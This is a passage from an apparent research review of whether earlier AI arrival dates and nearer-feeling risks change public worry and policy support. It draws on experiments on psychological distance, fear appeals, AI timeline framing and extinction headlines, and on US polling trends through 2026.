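| Policy attitudes, against unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

Writing the story made both risks feel closer, by almost the same amount. In the satellite experiment, people also became more supportive of the funding and more likely to say they would vote against politicians who would cut it. In the science experiment, support barely rose. The results for the expert stories were similar. Readers of the cancer story felt about 0.44 standard deviations closer to science funding than people who had written about celebrities and colored sounds (the difference between their rows in the table), but they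 were no more in favor of it.

The science experiment also shows that a correlation can be misleading here. People who felt closer to the issue had more favorable attitudes, so a standard statistical analysis estimated that closeness improved attitudes by 0.33 standard deviations, compared with unrelated writing. The actual gain was 0.10. Either something else about the program reduced support by 0.23, or, more plausibly, closeness affects attitudes less than the correlation suggests. Ashkinaze and colleagues say the analysis can't establish cause because they did not randomize closeness itself.

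Their preferred explanation for the difference between the two subjects is that people had already made up their minds about science funding. It had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellite security over the previous two years, and political ideology explained about six times as much of the variation in attitudes toward it. In the science experiment, the program improved attitudes among people who said they knew little about the subject (by 0.32 against the expert story and 0.21 against unrelated writing) and had almost no effect on the rest. This is decent evidence, but the experiments also asked different questions. The attitude score had seven items for satellites and only two for science, one of which asked how much people felt they had personally benefited from American science over the past decade. That is an odd way to measure support for funding.

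If the explanation is right, making AI feel near should change people's opinions of an unfamiliar proposal, such as safety standards for training large models, more than their long-held views of AI. This prediction assumes that the effect lasts, but Ashkinaze and colleagues measured everything immediately after the task. They also did not try to change when people expected anything to happen. They measured closeness by asking whether people could imagine the effects on their own lives and whether the issue felt relevant to them. A person can feel much closer to a satellite attack in this sense without expecting it any sooner, and a forecast that AI will arrive in 2030 does not by itself describe any effects for people to imagine.

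### Why support may not follow

People may doubt that the proposed measure would work. *The perceived psychological distance of climate change impacts*, a study of support for adapting to climate change, found that this doubt weakened the connection between distance, concern and support. Support did not depend on when people expected the effects to arrive, even after the analysis accounted for concern. Some participants in the satellite experiment similarly complained that their stories described a ruined day without explaining how better cybersecurity could have prevented it. In the 63-country study, a text about successful collective action, including the recovery of the ozone layer, increased support for climate policy. The text did not rely on making the danger seem near.

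For AI, the doubt may be harder to remove. Someone who learns that superintelligence could arrive in five years can't point to a past success in controlling anything like it, and may think that no government could act in time. They could be very worried and still see no policy worth supporting.

The effect of a date can also depend on people's political views. Rickard, Yang and Schuldt (2016), in *Here and now, there and then*, ran an experiment that closely resembles giving people different AI timelines. They told participants in New York State and Singapore that the climate of either New York City or Singapore would become unlike anything in recorded history in 2020, 2047 or 2066, with the place and year chosen at random. If nearness increases support, Americans should have supported climate policy most after reading about New York in 2020. But among American conservatives, support was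 highest after reading about New York in 2066, according to the University of Maine's *Study examines how perceived closeness of climate change influences opinions*. Politics made less difference among American liberals and people in Singapore. The result comes from one subgroup and one of six scenarios, so it could be partly chance, and it isn't enough to conclude that conservatives need distant dates. It does show that the earliest date isn't always the most persuasive. Conservatives may see 2020 as alarmist, or as too soon for any policy to help.

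Competing worries could limit concern as well as support. Climate Outreach's *Bringing climate change into the here and now* lists a "finite pool of worry" among the reasons people find it hard to keep climate change in mind. If people can only worry so much, becoming more afraid of AI would make them less afraid of something else, and a war or recession would make them worry less about AI. Sisco and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry and Finite Pool of Attention hypotheses*, found that attention to climate change fell as attention to the COVID-19 pandemic rose. But people who worried more about COVID-19 did not worry less about climate change, and if anything they worried more. So competing threats seem to reduce attention to a risk without reducing worry about it.

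Concern about AI can rise without AI becoming a higher priority, because a risk can only move up a ranking if another moves down. Someone who becomes equally more worried about AI and everything else will rank AI where they did before. Most of the experiments above asked about a single issue just after participants had spent several minutes on it, which makes that issue easy to favor, whereas voters hear about AI alongside many other problems.

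### When fear motivates and when it backfires

A near date may also frighten people, and communication researchers have argued for decades about whether fear helps. The best-known theory is the extended parallel process model, which Kim Witte published in 1992. According to Witte, people who receive a frightening message first judge how severe the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. They ignore the message if the threat seems trivial. If it frightens them, they then judge whether the recommended response works and whether they can carry it out. If they believe it works and they can do it, they try to control the danger by following the advice. Otherwise they try to control their fear, for example by denying the threat, avoiding the subject or deciding that the messenger is manipulating them. The model therefore predicts that frightening people will backfire when they don't see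 a workable response.

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum et al., 2015) is a meta-analysis of 248 samples totaling 27,372 people, mostly from research on health. Frightening messages changed attitudes, intentions and behavior in the recommended direction by an average of d = 0.29. They worked better when they also told people that the recommended action would be effective or that they could do it, and when people had to act only once. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired, so leaving out the reassurance seems to weaken the effect without reversing it.

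The 63-country study found more mixed effects. Its frightening text, written in the "doom and gloom" style, increased willingness to share climate information more than any other intervention did, even among skeptics. But it reduced tree planting, and it reduced support for climate policy among people whose initial belief in climate change was low to moderate. These results are compatible with those of Tannenbaum and colleagues, whose averages come mainly from messages about dangers that people could act on personally, such as by getting vaccinated. Climate policy is different because some people reject the premise and no individual can carry it out. AI policy is similar in both respects, so fear would probably be less useful for AI than it was in the health studies.

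Making a risk feel near may also change which of a person's existing feelings influence their judgment. *"Proximising" climate change reconsidered* (Brügger, Morton and Dessai, 2016) reports two experiments in which people who focused on nearby climate change relied more on their fear when judging the risk and deciding what to support, while those who focused on distant climate change relied more on their skepticism. If this is right, a nearer date would increase support among people who are already afraid and do little for others, so the average effect could be close to zero even though some people responded.

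An early date could also weaken the belief that anything can be done. When Rickard and colleagues chose their three dates, Rickard expected that 2020 might seem the most compelling but could also cause despair and helplessness. Moving the expected arrival of AI from 2060 to 2030 likewise makes the threat more immediate and removes thirty years of preparation time. In Witte's terms, this raises the threat and lowers the efficacy. A climate campaign can add a hopeful paragraph about what people can do, but someone who thinks AI safety needs decades of research would despair because of the date itself.

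## Experiments that gave people different AI arrival dates

In March 2024, Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults for *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, an experiment on AI similar to the one Rickard and colleagues had run on climate change. Three randomly assigned groups each read that transformative AI would cause job losses in a different year (2026, 2030 or 2060). A control group read nothing about dates.

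### Job losses in 2026, 2030 or 2060

According to *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), a summary from Menon's university, UC Merced, experts in each text predicted that advances in machine learning and robotics could replace workers in a wide range of jobs, from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. The harm was the same at every date, so any difference between the three groups would have to come from the date.

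Participants then estimated when AI would take over their own job and other people's jobs, and said how confident they were in those estimates. They also rated their worry about job loss and their support for policies including a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone), limits on automation, worker retraining and more funding for AI research.

Giving people an earlier date did not meaningfully change when they expected the job losses to happen. According to the article's abstract, it also generally did not increase their concern about job loss or their support for retraining, a basic income or limits on automation.

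Taken together, the three groups who read that AI might take jobs were modestly more concerned about unemployment caused by technology than the control group was, and they predicted that automation would come somewhat sooner. They did not want different policies from the control group. The year in the text made little difference.

The forecast therefore seems not to have led to action because it barely changed the date people expected. Menon and Zhang call Americans' beliefs about automation "stubborn". Zhang's earlier paper, "No Rage Against the Machines: Threat of Automation Does Not Change Policy Preferences" (2022), reached a similar conclusion about policy.

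### Whether 2060 worried people most

UC Merced's summary is confusing because it reports that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious about losing their jobs, but also that only the 2060 text raised worry significantly. The abstract doesn't support the idea that the 2026 text worried people more than the 2060 text did. At most, people who read an early date were a little more worried than the control group, and that difference could be due to chance.

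This doesn't mean that 2060 was the most worrying date. With about 610 people in each group, a difference from the control group has to reach about 0.11 standard deviations to be statistically significant. As an invented example, suppose the 2026, 2030 and 2060 texts raised worry by 0.08, 0.09 and 0.13 standard deviations. Only the 2060 result would be significant on its own. The average of all three would also be significant, because combining the groups makes the estimate more precise. But the 2026 and 2060 results would differ by only 0.05, which could easily be due to chance. These results would fit everything in the abstract and the summary, except that "shorter timelines" would be a loose description.

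If all three texts had the same true effect of 0.10, each would have only about a 42% chance of producing a significant result. It would not be surprising if one of the three did so, and chance would determine which one.

Menon and Zhang suggest that 2060 may have seemed more credible than claims of imminent disruption. This is plausible for 2026, which was less than two years away when people read the text. The explanation would also fit Rickard and colleagues' result for American conservatives, who were most supportive after reading the latest date. A forecast of 2026 could alarm people who believe it more than a forecast of 2060 would, but if fewer people believe it, the average effect could be the same or smaller.

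There is also evidence against this explanation. If people had believed the 2060 text and rejected the 2026 one, the 2060 group should have moved their own estimates toward 2060, unless they already expected something like that date. But the dates in the texts hardly changed anyone's estimates. An earlier survey by the research organization GovAI (2019) found that the American public put the chance of "high-level machine intelligence" within 10 years at 54%. People who think that shouldn't find 2030 outlandish, and might find 2060 reassuring.

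The same report found that Americans did not expect disruption of the labor market to increase with time, so they may well expect very capable AI soon without expecting it to take many jobs. Their beliefs about when AI will arrive may therefore be a poor guide to which forecasts of job losses they find credible. Menon and Zhang did not test how credible people found the forecasts. It also isn't clear that the 2060 forecast had a larger effect, so there may be no difference to explain.

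### What the null result can rule out

A null result, meaning a failure to find a statistically significant effect, tells us more when a study is large enough to detect small effects. The smallest effect that a comparison of two groups has an 80% chance of detecting is roughly

*d* = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/*n*),

where *n* is the number of people in each group. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for significance, and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of passing it. For 610 people per group, this gives *d* = 0.16. For 300 per group it gives 0.23, the figure that Ashkinaze and colleagues registered for their experiments on felt closeness.

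Even an effect of 0.16 standard deviations could matter in politics. If half of people support a policy, an effect of that size would raise support by about 8 percentage points. Menon and Zhang's experiment could easily have missed an increase of 3 or 4 points.

Earlier research on distance and time gives some idea of what effect sizes to expect. The table shows how likely Menon and Zhang were to detect effects of those sizes when comparing any two of their groups.

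| True effect (d) | Where earlier research found an average effect of this size | Chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | Climate action, after messages that reduce distance | 18% |
| 0.14 | Intentions, after messages about near rather than distant consequences | 69% |
| 0.20 | Perceived risk, after messages about near rather than distant consequences | 94% |

The experiments were probably large enough to detect an early date increasing worry as much as a near time frame increases perceived risk in health messages. But they would most likely have missed an effect on policy support as small as the average effect of climate messages on action. They would have needed about 4,400 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small.

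The effects that a study's result rules out depend on its estimate, whereas power describes what the study was likely to find before anyone ran it. If the difference between two groups were exactly zero, the 95% confidence interval would run from −0.11 to 0.11. If the difference were just short of significance, the interval would reach almost to 0.22. So each null result rules out effects above some value between 0.11 and 0.22, as long as the estimated difference wasn't negative. These calculations assume groups of equal size and a simple comparison of averages. Survey weights would widen the intervals, while adjusting for people's characteristics would narrow them.

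The experiment is much weaker evidence about what happens when people actually change their timelines. The dates in the two texts, 2026 and 2060, were 34 years apart, but if people gave them a weight of 0.32, as with professional forecasts of a recession, the two groups' own expected dates would differ by only about 11 years. If worry changes in proportion to the expected date, an effect of 0.16 from reading the text would then correspond to an effect of about 0.5 from changing one's own timeline by the full 34 years. Menon and Zhang found that the dates barely changed people's expectations, so the true weight was probably lower than 0.32, and the experiment could have missed an even larger effect of changing timelines.

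The experiment is fairly direct evidence that adding "2030" to a campaign leaflet would have little effect. It is much weaker evidence about whether Americans would become alarmed if they really came to expect AI in 2030, because hardly anyone in the experiment seems to have come to expect that.

### From job loss to catastrophe

Menon and Zhang measured concern about jobs, and it isn't clear whether a date should matter more or less for concern about catastrophe. One reason it might matter less is that people retire. Someone who was 45 in 2024 will be 81 in 2060 and has little personal reason to fear losing a job then, but a catastrophe in 2060 could still kill them or their children. If a date doesn't change worry about jobs, where it should make a large difference, it might not change worry about extinction either.

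On the other hand, most adults have thought about losing their job, and many already have opinions about automation. Ashkinaze and colleagues' results suggest that people's attitudes change more easily on unfamiliar subjects, and catastrophe from AI was probably less familiar in early 2024. A date could also do more for a danger that many people regard as science fiction, because a specific year may make it sound like something experts are really planning for. (Or it may make them sound like a doomsday cult.)

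The policies also differ. A basic income and retraining help people after AI has taken their jobs, and people's views of them depend partly on what they think of welfare in general. Measures against catastrophe, such as safety tests, are meant to prevent the harm. The message-testing firm Engagious asked Americans about six measures, including government tests of AI systems, compulsory incident reporting and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis. In the first round of research, respondents supported all six whether or not they worried about future catastrophic risks (*AI message testing August 2026*, 2026). If that holds more widely, a nearer date could make people much more worried without increasing support for these measures much, because people who aren't worried already support them.

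People in the experiment also read just one short text, while the public hears about AI repeatedly and from many sources. And AI has advanced a great deal since March 2024. Kestin and Soares (2026) point out in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* that by early 2026, AI systems were good enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad, more than a decade earlier than forecasters had predicted. This probably makes a forecast of 2030 easier to believe.

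No published experiment appears to have given people different AI arrival dates and then measured how much they worried about catastrophe. No one seems to have repeated Menon and Zhang's experiment with newer dates either. A good repeat would measure how credible people found the forecast and, both before and after they read it, when they expected AI to arrive. Without measuring those expectations, researchers can't distinguish people who ignore a date from people who accept it and remain calm.

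### Headlines about extinction

Other experiments varied what people read about the harm itself, without giving dates. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three of them, run between February and June 2024 with 9,300 people in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom. They tested the common complaint that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI already causes.

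Depending on their group, participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI threatening humanity's existence, about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. A control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups' headlines would differ in content but not style.

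The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 points in the third. These increases are probably around 0.2 standard deviations, if answers varied about as much as they usually do on such scales. On a ten-point version of the question, the increase was 0.31 points, but it was no longer significant after correction for the many hypotheses tested.

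The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second study, people who read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower out of ten, just short of significance after the correction. In the larger third study, the rating was 0.11 points higher, indistinguishable from zero. This fits the evidence on worry about COVID-19 and climate change. Gilardi says in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that public discussion of present and future risks "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

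Even people who had just read about extinction thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than extinction. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is somewhat surprising given how much worse extinction would be. They may not have taken the extinction scenario literally, or both ratings may have been near the highest they were willing to give.

The question about likelihood covered only what would happen "within the next ten years". A low rating could therefore come from someone who thinks AI will probably destroy humanity in 2050 as well as from someone who dismisses the danger entirely, and persuading each of them would take different arguments.

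*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues from an advocacy perspective that campaigns centered on extinction haven't produced sustained public mobilization. It attributes this to people's reluctance to think about death, their difficulty in grasping exponential growth, and the lack of any connection to their own lives. Hoes and Gilardi's results partly support this argument, since people did rate present harms as more likely. But headlines about extinction also raised the perceived danger of it, so people can respond to the subject.

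A more recent experiment used a text that stressed urgency without giving a year. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes how people see it, and found little sign that it does. To check that reading could change people's views at all, the researchers also gave 100 Americans excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks. One excerpt warned that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons and that the clock was ticking.

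The 97 people who passed a reading test answered questions before and after reading the articles. They became more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident that testing could make AI safe. The evidence for the first change was very strong, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000, meaning the data fit a change about 147,000 times better than no change. The Bayes factor for confidence in testing was 37. The results were inconclusive on whether people changed their views about humans losing control of AI, although the articles were about this sort of danger. Hou and colleagues asked different questions about control before and after the reading, which makes a real change harder to detect.

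They also asked whether AI would match human doctors and teachers within 10 to 20 years. They combined these answers with others about AI replacing people, and the evidence from the combined score favored no change by a factor of 7. The score is a rough measure of timelines because it includes questions about preference as well as capability, but people seem able to become more alarmed about AI without expecting it much sooner. The fall in confidence in testing is less encouraging for campaigners who want more testing.

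### Politicians' statements about jobs

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment on AI and jobs, with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Some participants read one of three fictitious statements by a politician, and the rest read none. The optimistic statement predicted new jobs and promised policies to promote AI, the pessimistic one predicted fewer and worse jobs and promised to protect workers, and the balanced one combined the two. Those who read a statement had to answer questions about it correctly before continuing, so they almost certainly knew what it contained.

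Everyone then said whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI, and whether they would sign one of three petitions on Change.org. In the control group, 64% wanted intervention and 45% were willing to sign. The table shows how the statements changed those figures.

| Statement | Wants politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −3.0 points |
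| Balanced | +4.0 points | −3.5 points |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | No significant change |

The pessimistic statement made people more likely to want politicians to act, but no more likely to sign a petition asking them to. Only about 3% of all participants went on to sign one on the website. When people chose among specific policies, all three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly increased support for regulation, redistribution and education. This suggests that bringing up the subject was enough to raise support.

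The increase of 6.7 points is about *d* = 0.14. Menon and Zhang would have had a 69% chance of detecting an effect of that size, so their failure to find any effect on policy views doesn't show that their dates had less effect than this pessimistic statement. The statements also promised government action, so some of the increase may have come from that promise rather than the bad news about jobs.

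Battiston and colleagues asked people how likely they were to lose their own job to automation or AI in the next five years, and found no significant differences between the groups. People therefore seem to have responded to the pessimistic statement because of the effect on workers in general, not because they felt personally threatened. But Battiston and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment by Anelli and others in which workers watched videos of a language model doing the main task of their own occupation. This changed their support for restrictions such as an automation tax and AI regulation, though not for ordinary redistribution. Showing people AI doing their job may be a more promising way to study nearness than giving them another date, because it makes AI feel closer than reading "2030" does.

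About two months later, Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the participants again and found no remaining differences between the groups. In the meantime, Donald Trump had won the US election and the German government had collapsed, so people had many other things to think about. With about 750 people per group, the second survey could reliably detect a difference of about 7 points in demand for intervention. It would probably have detected the pessimistic statement's full effect if that had lasted, but could easily have missed an effect half that size.

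The dates in Menon and Zhang's texts did little to change people's concern about automation, but other information can reduce it. In *The End of Work Feels Near*, Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) surveyed people in the United States and Germany, most of whom saw digital technology and automation as a major threat to overall employment. Reading scientific findings about the likely effects on jobs reduced these concerns, though responses depended on people's prior beliefs.

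### Asking people whether they have changed their minds

People who campaign on AI risk sometimes cite much larger effects than these. In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson argues that short timelines make public outreach the most urgent task in AI safety, and reports a pilot study as evidence that outreach works. One hundred people each read one of four short pieces about AI risk. Afterward, 79% said they were more concerned about catastrophe, and 81% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. Reading the piece and answering the questions took about three minutes on average.

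Wilson didn't measure anyone's concern before the reading. Participants only answered the question "Has this reading impacted your concern about catastrophic risks from AI" afterward, choosing "less concerned", "no change" or one of three degrees of "more concerned". The reading was obviously meant to worry people, so some participants may have said they were more concerned out of politeness, and the list of answers made that easy. Twenty of the participants were Wilson's friends and relatives, who may have been especially polite.

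Without a control group, there is no way to know how many people would have said the same after reading something else. Even after an article about bank regulation, a fair number might have said they were "slightly more concerned" about AI, because being asked the question could make them think about it. The 79% therefore can't be used to estimate how much the reading increased concern. It also can't be compared with the results of Menon and Zhang, who compared readers' worry with that of people who had read nothing about dates.

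Wilson assigned the four pieces at random, so they can be compared fairly. A story about humanity gradually losing control of AI got the highest scores, but the differences between the pieces weren't statistically significant. With 25 people per piece, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was large, about *d* = 0.8.

Kestin and Soares used a better method at a public event at Harvard in March 2026, asking the audience the same questions before and after. Soares, who is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and believes that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, gave a 13-minute talk on the subject. Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then spent 35 minutes questioning him and raising counterarguments, followed by 13 minutes of audience questions. Both times, people estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something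 similarly bad if companies developed it largely unimpeded, with no time frame specified.

Of about 180 people in the audience, 89 completed both surveys. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the change, because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved from one range to the next. Of the 89, 61% chose the same range both times, a third chose a higher one, and 7% chose a lower one.

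Only a third of the Harvard audience gave a higher estimate after an hour on the subject, while 79% of Wilson's readers reported more concern after three minutes. The two groups aren't really comparable, because the Harvard audience was already very worried and a small change might not have moved anyone's estimate into a new range. Still, the contrast is a good reason to distrust people's own reports of how much they have changed.

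The Harvard study has no control group either, and its participants chose to attend an event about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Some may have raised their estimates because they knew what the speaker hoped to hear, though the survey was anonymous. People who disliked the event may have been less likely to fill in the second survey. The speaker is also one of the paper's two authors, so a skeptical reader would want someone else to repeat the study.

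Audience members who were less familiar with AI risk raised their estimates more on average. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about it beforehand, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs, and the average increase was 12 percentage points. The average increase was 10 points among those with moderate familiarity and 3 points among those who had heard a great deal. None of the 10 self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. A wish to please the speaker doesn't easily explain this pattern, unless newcomers feel it more strongly than people who know the subject.

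*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) also found no significant change in AI experts' views after they read a short argument. The participants had a master's-level understanding of machine learning or at least a year's relevant work experience, and they rated their agreement with various statements about AI before and after the reading.

Both results fit those of Ashkinaze and colleagues. If familiarity matters in the same way for dates, telling people that "AI could arrive by 2030" will most affect those who have never thought about when AI might arrive, and there are probably fewer of them each year.

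## Whether the public became more worried as AI seemed closer

Menon and Zhang's texts barely changed people's estimates of when AI would take jobs, so their experiment couldn't show what happens when people do come to expect AI sooner. Polls from the past four years might show this, because AI has improved quickly and in public. If expecting AI sooner makes people more concerned, polls should show people expecting advanced AI earlier and worrying about it more. Pollsters have measured worry many times, but they have rarely asked when people expect advanced AI to arrive.

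### When the public expects advanced AI

The best-known estimates of when Americans expect advanced AI come from the Sentience Institute's nationally representative Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. In 2023, a sample of 1,099 adults estimated how many years away AGI, human-level AI and superintelligence were. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) reports median answers of two years for AGI and five years for the other two, which, taken literally, means the typical American expected superintelligence by 2028.

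There are good reasons not to take these estimates literally. The survey didn't define its terms, and respondents expected AGI three years before human-level AI, although the two usually mean much the same. Many evidently had something weaker in mind, perhaps a better chatbot. The medians also leave out everyone who answered "never", and people who had no idea had to guess because "not sure" wasn't an option.

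Another part of AIMS shows how much it matters whether people can answer "not sure". When asked how many years away sentient AI was, without that option, 20% said it already existed, 10% said it would never exist, and the rest gave a number. When asked whether AI could ever be sentient, with that option, 38% said they weren't sure, 24% said it never could be, and only 38% said it could. So about half the sample had said that sentient AI already existed or would exist in the future, but wouldn't say that it was possible.

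A Swedish survey shows the effect of "never" even more clearly. For *When Will AI Transform Society?*, Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) invited a random sample of 4,046 adults in 2024, and 1,026 took part. Respondents said whether AI would lead to each of six developments, and those who said yes chose the period when they expected it. The table covers four of the six.

| Development | Within 10 years | Later | Never | Median among those who expect it | Median among everyone |
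|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major medical breakthroughs | 57% | 25% | 17% | 6–10 years | 6–10 years |
| Major rise in unemployment | 28% | 13% | 59% | 6–10 years | Never |
| AI does all jobs as well as people | 13% | 15% | 72% | 11–15 years | Never |
| Superintelligence beyond human control | 10% | 25% | 66% | 11–15 years | Never |

The AIMS medians leave out people who said "never". If Fors Connolly and colleagues had done the same, they could have reported that Swedes expect AI to do every job within about 15 years. Their abstract says that Swedes expect AGI in more than 20 years, but only 5% chose that answer. The question's wording probably encouraged skepticism too, since "all types of jobs" is a demanding standard and AI researchers also give later dates when asked about whole jobs.

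Other polls are similarly unclear. In an undated American poll by the research firm Public First, 55% expected AI to reach human-level intelligence by the end of the 2030s, compared with 56% a year earlier. Yet Android Central reports an October 2025 poll of 1,770 Americans in which 61% thought it likely that AI would keep improving but never surpass human intelligence. Someone could hold both views by expecting AI to match human intelligence but never exceed it. Or many people may agree with whichever plausible statement they are shown.

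Our World in Data points out that long series of comparable answers about AI are rare. One of the few is a YouGov question about whether robots will become more intelligent than humans. According to Our World in Data's description, people can answer that most robots already are, that robots will be able to surpass humans in the future, or that they never will. Someone who used to expect this in 2100 and now expects it in 2030 would give the same answer, so the series can't show whether timelines have shortened.

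In the closest 2026 equivalent, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 Americans how AI compares with professionals at specific tasks now and how they expect it to compare in a decade.

| Task | AI is better than professionals now | AI will be better in a decade |
|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 47% | 45% |
| Creating software | 34% | 37% |
| Conducting scientific research | 26% | 28% |
| Driving cars | 14% | 22% |
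| Performing surgery | 14% | 21% |

Judging by these answers, Americans expect AI to be only slightly better in 2036 than it was in 2026. Up to a quarter weren't sure, depending on the task, and some people may have repeated their first set of answers without much thought. But expectations don't seem to have risen over time. In an earlier survey, YouGov found that 55% expected AI to translate better than professionals within a decade, compared with 45% in 2026.

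Even so, a slight majority in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) said AI was developing faster than they had expected. They may be surprised by how far AI has come without thinking it will go much further.

### How concern has changed since 2022

Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) shows the clearest trend in concern. It lists answers to a question about how people feel about the increased use of AI in daily life.

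| Date | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

The share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose by 14 points in eight months, just after the release of ChatGPT, which had 100 million monthly users by February 2023. The share then stayed level for three years, while AI went from writing passable essays to reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The lack of change is hard to reconcile with the idea that people worry more as AI gets closer, unless the public didn't notice that it was getting closer.

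Although overall concern has stayed level, McClain and Park (2026) report in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* that it has kept rising among young adults. The share of all adults who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years also rose, from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. Other polls have found similar shares, including 65% in a May 2026 poll by CBS News (2026).

AIMS is the only survey in which expected dates and concern both moved as the theory predicts. Between 2021 and 2023, people came to expect sentient AI sooner, and the share who thought AI might harm them personally rose from 51% to 59%. However, the wording of the question about dates changed between the two waves, and Anthis and colleagues advise caution about the result. ChatGPT's release between the waves could also have caused both changes by itself.

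YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race. Its *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, published in September 2026, reports that the share of liberals who are concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026. The share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

A comparison of just two dates makes this look steadier than it was. The national figure was 46% in 2023, but only 37% in March 2025, and then 43% in June of that year, according to YouGov (2025). Concern about extinction therefore seems to have fallen during two years of rapid progress. The later rise is only just larger than chance would produce. YouGov gives a margin of error of about 4 points for one such poll, and for the change between two polls the margin is

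√(4² + 4²) ≈ 5.7 points.

Pew's figure could stay level while YouGov's rose among liberals for several reasons. Pew asks about AI in daily life, and people can start to fear extinction without minding AI on their phones any more than before. Pew also asks whether concern outweighs excitement, so someone who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and is much more concerned now gives the same answer both times. Finally, a change among liberals has a smaller effect on the national figure. If they make up 30% of adults, a 19-point rise among them adds less than 6 points.

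The word "concerned" is also ambiguous. When people are asked how concerned they are about possible extinction, some answer based on how likely they think it is, and others based on how bad it would be. Someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand could reasonably answer either "very concerned" or "not at all".

The measured level of concern depends heavily on who asks and how. An NBC News poll found that 26% of voters had a favorable view of AI in March 2026 (The Washington Times, 2026). Four months later, a HarrisX poll found that 56% did (Barrab, 2026). The favorable share is very unlikely to have doubled in that time, especially since Gallup (2026) found that Americans had cooled toward AI during 2026 after two years of warming to it. Changes in opinion can be tracked reliably only by comparing answers to the same question from the same pollster.

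### The warnings of September 2026

In September 2026, several leading figures in the AI industry publicly warned about its dangers. Pollsters surveyed Americans shortly before and shortly after the warnings, which makes this a weak natural experiment. Nearly everyone could hear the warnings, so there was no control group, and a midterm election campaign under way at the time could also have affected opinion. The warnings were mainly about danger, so even a large change in opinion wouldn't show that people were responding to how soon AI might arrive.

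Polls reported in 2026 found widespread concern about AI. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reported a Politico poll in which most people thought AI could destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), apparently about the same poll, reports that about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

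These numbers are high, but questions asked only once can't show a change. Quinnipiac had asked one of its questions twice before, about whether AI will do more harm or good in people's day-to-day lives. The trend tables in Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) give the earlier figures.

| Date | More harm than good | More good than harm | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 44% | 38% | 18% |
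| March 2026 | 55% | 34% | 11% |
| September 2026 | 53% | 34% | 13% |

The warnings made no visible difference to this answer. The large rise happened earlier, between April 2025 and March 2026, and much of it seems to have come from people who previously had no opinion. But the question is about daily life, so fear of extinction could have risen sharply in September without changing the answers. A person who has just heard that AI might escape human control may still expect it to be useful at work.

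Polls about the speed of AI development are closer to the subject of the warnings. An Economist/YouGov poll found that 71% of Americans thought AI was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026), published in mid-May. At the end of May the figure was 65%, according to YouGov (2026). In October, after the warnings, a poll by the Associated Press and the research center NORC found 64%, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). About 12% of respondents gave no view in YouGov's late May poll, compared with almost none in AP-NORC's, which should if anything have made the October figure higher. These polls show no sign that the warnings made more people think AI was moving too fast.

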